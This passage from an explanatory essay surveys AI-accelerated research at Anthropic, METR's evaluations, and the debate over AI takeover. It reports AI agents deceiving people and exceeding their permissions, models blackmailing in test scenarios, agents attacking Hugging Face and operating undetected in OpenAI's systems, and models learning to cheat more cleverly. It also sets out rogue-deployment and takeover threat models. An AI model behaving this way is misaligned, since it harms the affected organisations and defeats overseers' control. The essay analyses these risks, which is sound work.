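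Mowshowitz reports that METR questioned the method behind that rating but agreed that the risk is low. The agreement deserves only moderate weight. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the document. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions and METR changed none of its conclusions. The reviewers could judge whether Anthropic's argument was coherent, but unlike the Hugging Face investigators, they had no records of the models' behaviour to check it against. Anthropic has since announced wider access for independent evaluators, and METR expects different terms for its future reviews.

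## How much do they speed up AI research?

METR saw far more of Anthropic's internal records in a separate investigation in 2026, when its staff spent 11 weeks at the company to find out how much AI is speeding up the development of better AI. The answer affects how long every limit described so far might last. Researchers may eventually fix models that forget what they learned, trust forged documents or design useless evaluations, and faster research would bring those fixes sooner.

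A better model can also speed up work on its successor, which can then speed up work on the one after that. Taken far enough, this leads to recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes as an AI system fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor. "We are not there yet," the company wrote in June 2026, adding that recursive self-improvement is not inevitable. Luisa Rodriguez, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, warns that well before that stage, each round leaves people less time to check that a new model is safe before it helps to build the next one.

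### Code, time and progress

Anthropic reports that Claude writes more than 80% of the code the company merges into its systems. That figure is a poor guide to how much Claude speeds up research, because the rest of the work can take as long as before, as it can with software releases.

The time saved is more informative. If a share *f* of the work becomes *s* times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

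$$S = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

Suppose a researcher spends 16 hours of a 40-hour week (40%) on coding, and AI makes coding ten times as fast. The coding now takes 1.6 hours and the other work still takes 24, so the week's work takes 25.6 hours, which is about 1.6 times as fast as before. Even if coding took no time, the week's work would be only about 1.7 times as fast.

Researchers who work 1.6 times as fast don't necessarily make progress 1.6 times as fast. If a company's chips can run 100 experiments a week and are already busy, a team that can now prepare 160 has to leave 60 of them waiting. Choosing the best 100 still speeds up progress, but probably by less than 60%.

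The formula's figure can also be too low, because people work differently when code is quick to produce. A researcher might try ten versions of an idea instead of spending a day deciding which is best. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, starts from Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. He concludes that coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's effective output.

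A standard formula from economics shows how this could happen. If output is proportional to code^0.4 × (other work)^0.6, eight times as much code raises output by a factor of 8^0.4, or 2.3, with no change in the other work. This assumes that each line is as good and as concise as before. If half of today's code is padding, the real increase in code is fourfold and output rises by a factor of only 1.7. Kwa makes the same assumption about quality, and notes that some of his colleagues disagree with his modelling and his conclusion.

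### Where things stood in 2025

In August 2025 Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers. They could fully delegate up to 20% of their tasks to Claude, mostly the tedious ones, according to *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025). If delegating a fifth of the work took none of the engineers' time and Claude didn't help with the rest, they would be 1.25 times as fast.

Respondents to a survey by METR (2026) gave a similar figure for that year. Looking back, they estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, compared with 2 times in March 2026. METR had reasons to doubt the size of these estimates, including that programmers in its 2025 trial had believed AI made them faster when it had slowed them down.

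In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and the estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models. It also doesn't measure speed. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and had no effect on the rest, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast.

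### METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is the best outside evidence so far on overall progress. METR worked on it from 12 August to 29 October with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse the data.

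The evaluators saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, as well as data on training computation, the efficiency of training methods, staff numbers and spending on agents. They also interviewed about 15 people. Mowshowitz, who quotes METR's list on thezvi, notes that Anthropic withheld information in a few cases because it was too sensitive.

METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the period before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR also considered other evidence and judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

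Three unreleased models contributed a good deal to this result. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that they finished training between July and October 2026. Without them, thezvi points out, someone could argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and progress had otherwise continued at the old rate. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7. METR got a higher figure because it included the newer models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

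### How much of it is due to AI?

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI accounts for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase. Without AI, progress would be about 1.2 times as fast as before, so AI makes it about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be. This doesn't mean that AI does 80% of the research. In the earlier example, tenfold faster coding also made a researcher about 1.6 times as fast, and people still did all the other work.

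METR reached its estimate partly by ruling out other causes. It is confident that the acceleration didn't come from faster growth in training computation. Rodriguez says that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration in late 2025 but would not explain why it lasted. The timing also fits, because progress sped up around the time Claude became good enough to write code on its own for hours.

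AI might have this effect by letting researchers try more ideas. One researcher told METR in an interview that colleagues had found promising directions only because they could give Claude ten ideas at once and see which worked. Staff mostly described AI as an assistant, though METR saw signs that AI would soon do more of the research by itself.

Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures for themselves. In informal polls on the company's chat system, users of its most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, twice what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered these polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

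Even smaller figures of this kind are hard to believe. In April 2026, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explained that a fourfold gain would mean Anthropic valued its AI as much as having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. The post considered this very unlikely.

### Another reading of the scores

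Toby Ord calculates a smaller acceleration from the same scores, Rodriguez reports. Ord points out that Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability, and that without this jump progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. For example, suppose models used to gain 14 points a year and gained 26.6 in the last year, or 1.9 times as many. If the larger training run contributed 7 of those points, the remaining 19.6 are 1.4 times the old rate. The next year would bring another jump only if Anthropic scaled up training in the same way again.

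METR also gets 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. Anthropic may have been catching up after a slow start, or its models may be less closely tuned to the benchmarks than its rivals' models. Changing other parts of the analysis produced estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, though Rodriguez reports that almost all were around two. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tested the finding with public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced.

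In reply to Ord, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris argues that METR based its conclusion mainly on other evidence, and that the test scores are only the part Anthropic allowed it to publish. He may well be right, but outsiders can't check the unpublished evidence. Still, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so its prior views are unlikely to explain its conclusion. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speedup factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to thezvi.

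The benchmark figures may also overstate or understate progress on ordinary work. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of METR's summary, gives reasons for both possibilities. METR may have overestimated the acceleration because the index favours tasks that a program can check and because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. It may also have underestimated the acceleration, since the index has sometimes risen more slowly than the models' effect on real work. The rise in mathematics scores, for instance, hasn't sped up much, even though models went from contest problems to Millennium Prize Problems in the same period.

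### What Anthropic redacted

METR sent Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions, say that parts were redacted and list the kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss. Outsiders therefore know, for example, that METR saw forecasts for future models, but they can't read the forecasts or check whether they support METR's conclusions.

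The redactions affect the 80% figure most, because they cover most of the reasoning behind it. The 1.9 figure is easier to check, since anyone can repeat the calculation with scores for the released models. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations are very unsure how to combine it. It accepts that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

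Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, explained the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details are commercially sensitive and could give other developers a roadmap for going faster. The second concern is serious because a full explanation of how to speed up AI research would help everyone who wants to do so. But Anthropic could still show the evidence in confidence to more reviewers or to a government.

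### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for handling more dangerous models, requires it to take a position on the same question. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet the policy's threshold for automated research. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is that Anthropic observes or expects two years of normal progress in one year. In the second case, AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and further acceleration must seem likely if the trend continues. Under the policy, doubling researchers' productivity is not the same as doubling the pace of progress.

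In a May 2026 review, METR (2026) had already judged that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about this risk. The report relied on a small staff survey and didn't account for the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

In its public risk report of August, Anthropic acknowledged a marked speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes Anthropic as adding that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators.

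Nobody can measure progress precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so "less than 2" was accurate but misleading. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. METR considers it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, but most of the researchers involved at both organisations lean towards thinking it had not.

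The published estimates then rose quickly.

| 2026 | Document | Acceleration or threshold |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's public risk report | less than 2 |
| September | system card for Claude Opus 5.5 | at least 1.5 |
| by early November | system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | about 1.7 |
| 5 November | METR's assessment | 1.9 on the index, about 2 overall |
| 9 November | system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | that model has not met the threshold, but this is uncertain |
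| 10 November | Anthropic's filing for its share sale | threshold met |

The last two entries are compatible because a system card covers one model, while Anthropic based its decision in the filing on its overall rate of progress and on "what we expect from future models". Four days before the filing, Ajeya Cotra of METR made a stronger claim in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), that the company seemed to have already crossed the threshold. This was her personal opinion, and she had not seen the unredacted report.

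A company has good reason to use forecasts for such a decision, because a benchmark score in October reflects research that people and models did months earlier. If it waits for the scores, it may act too late. Anthropic admitted in its filing that it had recognised a significant past acceleration only after it had happened. But it didn't name the future models it had in mind or say how much acceleration it expects from them, so the decision is even harder to check than METR's estimate.

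On 5 November, McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own report on its progress "in the coming weeks", but the report doesn't seem to have appeared by the end of the month. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced two measures in an essay. The company had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. It also requires a 14-day wait before any new model that advances the frontier can be used for research on future models, except for safety work, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

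Anthropic's three unreleased models finished training roughly one to two months apart, so a 14-day wait before using a model for research takes up perhaps a third of the time between them. With a wait of 60 to 90 days, a newer model might finish training before the previous one could be used.

### Judgement and computing power

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) provides the clearest evidence that agents can't yet do research alone. The researchers gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome.

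Two cases can't establish a failure rate. If agents produced acceptable research 30% of the time, both attempts would still fail 49% of the time (0.7²). The original authors knew the questions better than anyone, but they had also chosen their own approach and may have judged a different one too harshly. Anthropic's internal models are also newer. Still, the result fits other evidence on judgement. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the success of OpenAI's agents on the company's own research depends heavily on the kind of task.

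Kirgis and colleagues' result is also compatible with METR's, because an agent that does the engineering well but chooses badly can still save a researcher a lot of time. But as coding gets faster, the remaining work limits progress more. In the 40-hour example, coding now takes only 1.6 of the 25.6 hours, so making it another ten times faster would save less than an hour and a half. Large further gains would have to come from the other 24 hours, in which people decide what to try and what the results mean.

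Computing power may be a tighter limit. METR had thought a marked acceleration would be surprising. It reasoned that new ideas get harder to find and progress depends on ever more computing power, so other inputs would have to grow a great deal to compensate.

Whether the process feeds itself depends on how quickly the work gets harder. Suppose each new generation of models makes research *s* times as fast, while the next generation takes *d* times as much work. If one generation takes time *T*, the next takes

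$$T_{\text{next}} = T\cdot\frac{d}{s}$$

If the first generation of AI takes 12 months to develop, each generation doubles the speed of research, and the work gets no harder, the next three generations take 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and an infinite series would take two years in total. If the work required also doubles each time, every generation still takes 12 months. If the work doubles but research becomes only 1.6 times as fast each time, the second generation takes 15 months and the third almost 19.

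Cunningham and colleagues argued in September 2026 that the feedback was not yet self-sustaining. METR's findings two months later are consistent with this, because a one-time rise to twice the old pace would produce the same scores as the first year of a process that keeps accelerating. Only further increases would distinguish the two, and METR saw signs that some growth rates had recently risen again. It found no shortage of computing power, data or better algorithms that would stop progress in the next 12 months. However, its view of these bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed data, and thezvi notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis.

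## Could AI systems take over soon, and why do informed people disagree?

If AI keeps speeding up AI research, models could overcome some of their present limits within a few years, or perhaps much sooner. Paul Christiano, who headed safety at the US government's main AI agency until 2026 and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, fears that this could end in a takeover. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) defines a takeover as AI systems pursuing goals and running the world as people run it today. The US president would have no more chance of stopping them than an ordinary person has of stopping the American military. The definition doesn't require anyone to die, though Christiano considers many deaths reasonably likely.

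### What a takeover would require

An AI takeover would require a group of agents working together for a long time, because no model could take over with one clever answer. The agents would have to find resources, survive attempts to stop them, gain real power, and have some reason to do so.

| Requirement | Evidence from 2025 | Evidence from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks of reliable independent work | GPT-5's 50% time horizon was about 2 hours and 15 minutes | Agents finish some software projects that take people weeks, but OpenAI's agents fail more than half of its two-to-four-hour research jobs |
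| Money and computers obtained without help | In simulations, models rented computers but failed bank-style identity checks; Claude's shop lost money | Agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers; no public test seems to show agents paying their own way for long |
| Escape from detection and shutdown | Models struggled to set up lasting copies of themselves | Agents broke into OpenAI's own systems for a week before an alert exposed them |
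| Power over people or machines | Models out-argued elite debaters, but most of the effect faded | GPT-6 Astra took control of a hardened operating system in a developer's test; no model could load a simulated washing machine |
| A reason to try | Models resorted to blackmail in invented situations | Agents attacked a real company, mainly to learn how a scorer worked |

The evidence from 2026 is more worrying in every row, but none of it shows anything close to a takeover. An attempt would probably need all five things at once. If each independently had a 50% chance, the chance of having all five would be about 3% (0.5⁵).

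These abilities aren't independent, though. A model that can work well for weeks will probably also be better at earning money and avoiding detection. Agents inside an AI company already have part of what they would need to take over, because they run on its computers and often have access to its code. People may also hand over power voluntarily, for instance by putting an agent in charge of a company's purchasing or security.

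### METR's assessment of GPT-5

Before GPT-5 came out in August 2025, METR spent three weeks investigating whether the model could cause a catastrophe by acting on its own. OpenAI summarises the assessment in GPT-5's system card, the document it publishes about a model's safety. METR considered three threats:

- The model speeds up AI research so much that far more dangerous systems arrive before anyone is ready. METR's threshold was making researchers more than ten times as fast.
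- The model misleads researchers about its abilities or sabotages their work. It would have to plan ahead and keep up the deception through many tests.
- The model copies itself to other machines and survives there. It would have to find money and computing power while people tried to shut it down.

METR judged all three unlikely, mainly because GPT-5 fell far short of the independence they require. Each would take a long stretch of work, often while people tried to stop the model. GPT-5's 50% time horizon was about 2 hours and 15 minutes, compared with 1 hour and 30 minutes for the older o3. It failed at least seven of the test tasks on every attempt, and METR was confident that these failures reflected real limits in its ability.

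Those failures would prove little if the model had failed on purpose. METR used another model to read the reasoning from 789 runs and found no clear evidence of deliberate failure, although GPT-5 sometimes recognized that it was being tested and once identified the exact task. METR also asked OpenAI about things it couldn't check itself, such as whether training had directly pressured the model to hide misaligned reasoning. OpenAI said it hadn't, so part of the argument depends on OpenAI's unverified answers.

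METR thought its conclusions would also hold for a better model, as long as the improvement was no larger than the one from o3 to GPT-5. Another improvement of that size would bring the horizon to about 3 hours and 20 minutes, but Claude Opus 4.5 reached 4 hours and 49 minutes that November. Both figures have wide uncertainty, and a five-hour horizon is still far too short for any of the three threats. Even so, an assessment that allows for only one more improvement of that size can go out of date within months.

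Progress could also accelerate considerably without reaching the research threshold. Anthropic's policy treats a doubling in the pace of progress as dangerous, and researchers could double the pace without becoming ten times as fast.

### Rogue deployments inside four companies

METR noted that if it had found serious risks in GPT-5, the best time for precautions would already have passed. Developers use their models internally before releasing them, so an assessment timed to the release comes late. According to METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025), the GPT-5 work inspired it to assess whole companies at regular intervals instead of one model at a time.

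The first such assessment, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), covers 16 February to 16 March 2026. It examines whether agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a rogue deployment, which METR defines as a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. The four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, and to unpublished information about how they used the models. METR divided the question into means, motive and opportunity.

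The agents had considerable means. METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) explains that they could complete software projects that take experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. In MirrorCode, a benchmark by Epoch AI and METR, an agent has to recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code. Agents did much worse at tasks that required strategic judgement, stealth or an understanding of what an opponent would do, all of which a rogue deployment would need.

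As for motive, agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions, sometimes egregiously, to finish the task or appear to have finished it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done anything egregious to gain long-term power.

METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company had made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust in the coming months.

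The attack on Hugging Face in July fits this assessment well. OpenAI's agents operated without permission for days, but the company stopped them once it had investigated. However, the agents made little effort to survive, so the outcome is weak evidence of how well they would have resisted if they had tried.

The conclusions are more independent than those of METR's earlier work, because the companies had no right to approve the report. However, they could withdraw without public notice until they approved the use of their information, and they could remove unpublished details. METR mentioned removals only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. It also admits that its need for good relations with the companies affected its choices, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. One reader of the summary commented that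 the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. These limits matter most for comparisons between companies, which METR deliberately avoided. They matter less for the finding that small rogue deployments were plausible, since the companies would have had no reason to make that sound worse than it was.

### *AI 2027* and its revisions

METR's finding describes agents in one month. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, is a scenario about where such agents could lead. In it, a fictional American company uses AI to automate coding and then research, and soon has systems far more capable than people. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a misaligned system could move against humans as early as 2030, once it had automated enough of the economy to survive without them. In a second ending,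 people keep control of the AI, but a small group of company owners and officials ends up holding power.

When the team began writing, the scenario's dates roughly matched Kokotajlo's median for the start of very rapid progress. By publication, his median had moved from 2027 to 2028. Co-author Eli Lifland says in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that nearly everyone on the team saw 2027 as one of the most likely years. Someone can believe this and still have a much later median. For example, if they give 2027 a 20% chance, 2028 15%, 2029 10% and each later year 5%, their most likely year is 2027 but their median is 2030.

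Since then the forecasts have shifted by years in both directions, and they refer to different milestones. An "automated coder" is good enough that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. A "superhuman AI researcher" can take over AI research, and a "top-expert-dominating AI" can automate all white-collar work.

| Date | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo's median for very rapid progress is 2028 |
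| January 2026 | AI codes on its own in the early 2030s; superintelligence in 2034 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder is mid-2028 |
| November 2026 | a superhuman AI researcher is likely in 2027; 35–65% chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 |

The January dates come from Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. Kokotajlo wrote at the time that progress seemed somewhat slower than in the scenario. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), his median date for an automated coder was then late 2029, a little earlier than the newspaper's date. thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* quotes the November forecasts, which assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much. Lifland's median date for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027.

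The biggest reason for the November change was METR's report on Anthropic. If that report is right, AI is speeding up research about five months earlier than in the scenario. Kokotajlo had thought an acceleration like the one that occurred was only about 4% likely.

An observation that surprising should change a forecast, but how much depends on how well one can trust and interpret it. Someone who gives a 20% chance to very fast progress should raise it to 71% if METR's findings are ten times as likely under fast progress as under slower progress, but only to 33% if they are twice as likely. Because of Anthropic's redactions, outsiders have little to help them choose between those two ratios.

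Some people who share the group's worries don't accept the new dates. Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also thinks some people are overreacting to METR's report, since the companies had been describing a similar pace for months.

### The warnings of November 2026

Christiano gave an even more alarming assessment in his lectures that month, saying there was a high risk of takeover within three years and some risk within six to 12 months. He thought the outcome would be "something like a coin flip" if companies built AI as quickly and easily as they could. People often quote that as a 50% forecast, but he expects companies to be more careful and hopes the true probability is much lower. He also stressed that the probability can't be calculated from a model or past record, so any figure is a personal judgement.

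In September he said that AI might be able to automate AI research completely within several months to several years, Mint's *After Anthropic's Jacob Coxon, OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano warns AI* reports. He argues that better algorithms would then produce better AI researchers, and that superintelligence could follow quickly. He expects superintelligent systems to have advantages in hacking, politics, persuasion, robotics and new weapons.

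The rest of the argument is about why an AI system would try to take over. Reinforcement learning rewards models for high scores, and Christiano thinks it is producing models that increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. A system that aims for a high score has a reason to gain control of whatever determines the score, including the people who can change it.

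Christiano sees the attack on Hugging Face as nearly the same sequence of events as a takeover attempt, except that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles to overcome or aim to take over completely. Those two main missing steps are the hardest part of his case to support, because they distinguish a takeover from elaborate cheating on a test. The attack is good evidence that training can produce large, coordinated and harmful actions that nobody asked for, but we can't infer from it how a more capable system would behave if people were an obstacle to a high score.

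The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel summarised another of Christiano's estimates as a 1 in 3 chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year, if nothing slows development (thezvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*). The chance that such a system exists and attacks is lower.

Progress would have to get much faster for Christiano's short timeline to be right, because existing trends wouldn't bring the necessary abilities so soon. The 50% horizon of OpenAI's agents on the company's own research was about 130 minutes in October 2026 and had been doubling every five months. At that rate, it would reach about 11 hours by October 2027. At the fastest rate on METR's chart, 17-fold a year, it would reach about 37 hours, roughly one working week.

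METR's Ajeya Cotra has given a similar warning. Mother Jones quotes her as writing that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, and that systems from such a process could quickly develop new weapons and "very easily overpower human civilization". The word "naively" marks an extrapolation that she doesn't fully endorse. Mother Jones also notes that the community making these warnings is small and that Cotra and Christiano are married, so their views aren't two independent assessments. Most people in that community still think extreme risks are more likely to be years away than months.

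### A case that doesn't depend on today's models

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods and understanding, it will kill everyone. They would reach the same conclusion if progress took decades. They give no date, because they think the outcome is much easier to predict than the timing.

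Their argument starts with how models are trained. Developers don't write a model's goals. They adjust billions of parameters until the behaviour looks right, and many different internal aims could produce that behaviour in training. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which shaped humans to pass on their genes, yet people invented contraception and enjoy sweeteners that contain almost no energy. Similarly, a superintelligence might pursue a goal that overlapped with its developers' wishes only during training. More energy and materials would help it achieve almost any such goal, and so would preventing humans from interfering. Developers would have only one chance to get this right, because they couldn't correct a system that had already taken over.

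This argument is about systems that could load a washing machine, so a current model's failure to do so doesn't count against it. The relevant evidence is how well developers can control what training produces, and that evidence is mixed. OpenAI unintentionally trained a model to probe its systems more often, but the anti-scheming training of 2025 made covert actions much rarer, at least in tests.

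The comparison with evolution also has limits. Developers can examine a model at every stage and change its training if they dislike what they find, which evolution could not do with early humans. They can also study weaker models before they build stronger ones. Clara Collier objected in the magazine *Asterisk* that the claim of a single chance relies on a sudden jump in ability, for which the book offers little argument. If ability rises gradually, people could learn from failures like the one in July. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that lessons from systems too weak to take over may not apply to one that can. That answer becomes stronger the faster research accelerates, because each generation then has less in common with the last one that people studied.

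Their argument has several steps, and nobody has tested the last ones, so it is a stronger case for great caution about superintelligence than for near-certainty of death.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the idea of a sudden superintelligence. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI with electricity, which transformed the economy over decades. Factories took almost 40 years to get most of the benefit of electric motors, because owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products with it, and getting people to adopt them, and argue that there are limits to how fast each step can happen. By one estimate they cite, 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of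 all working hours.

They also distinguish intelligence from power. A more capable system can do more harm only if people give it access to money, machines or secrets. Besides training a model to pursue the right goals, companies can limit its access, keep records of what it does, require approval for important actions and build in ways to switch it off. Businesses already use similar controls on employees, who may turn out to be dishonest.

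Slow adoption fits much of the evidence, such as the finding that AI raised coding activity far more than software releases. Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that people were already adopting AI much faster than earlier technologies. A more important reply is that the danger in *AI 2027* begins inside an AI company, where adoption is fastest. Claude already writes most of the code that Anthropic merges, and slow adoption in other places, such as hospitals, does not slow that down.

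The July attack counts against the argument that developers can keep AI systems under control. OpenAI had the money, the expertise and a strong interest in keeping its agents contained, and it still missed warnings from late May onwards. However, the accident led to an investigation, a pause and stricter rules, much like accidents with other dangerous technologies, and that process works as long as each accident is small enough to survive.

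Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Researchers have since come close to testing this. In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, Claude increased donations to charity much more than professional canvassers did. Giving away part of a £1 bonus is only very mildly against one's interests, but the result still counts somewhat against the prediction.

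The two camps later set out what they agreed on in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Both accepted that present systems are a normal technology, and that a sufficiently strong general AI would not be normal if it arrived and companies deployed it within the next decade. They disagree mainly about how likely that is to happen.

### Missing abilities

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks language models are the wrong starting point. One of his arguments is that a model writes one token at a time and can go wrong at each. If each token has a 1% chance of making the answer unacceptable, a 100-token answer has only a 37% chance of being acceptable (0.99¹⁰⁰), and a 1,000-token answer has almost none.

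Results from 2026 contradict the simple form of this argument. Claude and Levent Alpöge produced a correct proof of about 17 million lines. A model that can detect and correct its mistakes, or use a program that does so, doesn't accumulate errors the way the formula assumes.

LeCun's argument about the physical world has held up better. He estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has received roughly 20 megabytes of visual information a second, or about 10¹⁵ bytes in total. That is some 50 times as much as the text used to train a large language model. He concludes that text alone can't teach a system how the world works, and in September 2026 he still held that language models would not lead to human-level intelligence. AI systems struggle with laundry and 3D models of bathrooms, which supports his argument, although developers can also train them on video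 and on robots' experience.

It is less clear that a takeover requires these abilities. An AI that is poor at handling physical objects could hire people, deceive them or take over machines that already work. But it would depend on human help for longer, which would give people more opportunities to discover what it was doing.

LeCun also doubts that AI would have a motive to take over. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that humans want to dominate because they evolved as social animals that had to survive, whereas AI did not evolve and needn't have such a drive. But an agent may seek access and allies because they help with a task. Some of the July agents collected passwords for that reason, though no one had given them a survival instinct.

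Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI* reports that Gary Marcus, who considers unreliability the central weakness of these systems, expects AI to worsen cyberattacks, biological weapons and disinformation but sees no credible scenario for human extinction in the near term. He may or may not rule out a takeover in Christiano's sense, which people could survive. Unreliability is probably a better protection against a takeover than against ordinary misuse, because a criminal can try again after a failed attack, whereas agents trying to take over might reveal themselves with their first serious mistake.

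### What the forecasts refer to

Forecasts of AI disaster are hard to compare because people are predicting different events. CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* quotes a petition against building superintelligence, which gives one common definition of it as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The report also gives odds estimated by Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, and Max Tegmark, a professor at MIT.

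| Forecaster | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | takeover, if companies build AI as fast and as easily as they can | about 50% |
| AI Futures Project | AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028, without a deliberate slowdown | 35% to 65% |
| Evan Hubinger | AI kills all humans within ten years | more than 10% |
| Max Tegmark | people lose control within a few decades, in an unrestrained race to build superintelligent robots | far above 50% |
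| Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | median 2050 |

The last forecast, from a survey in April and May 2026, gives a much later date than the others. The institute also asked superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, whose median answer was 2047. Both dates are conditional on such AI arriving before 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely. The experts' answers therefore imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5).

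The panel's date of 2050 is late partly because of how the milestone is defined. If AI surpassed the best professionals in AI research, hacking and weapons design but remained mediocre at one kind of office work, the milestone would not have been reached, although a takeover might already be possible. The date is therefore weak evidence that the next ten years are safe.

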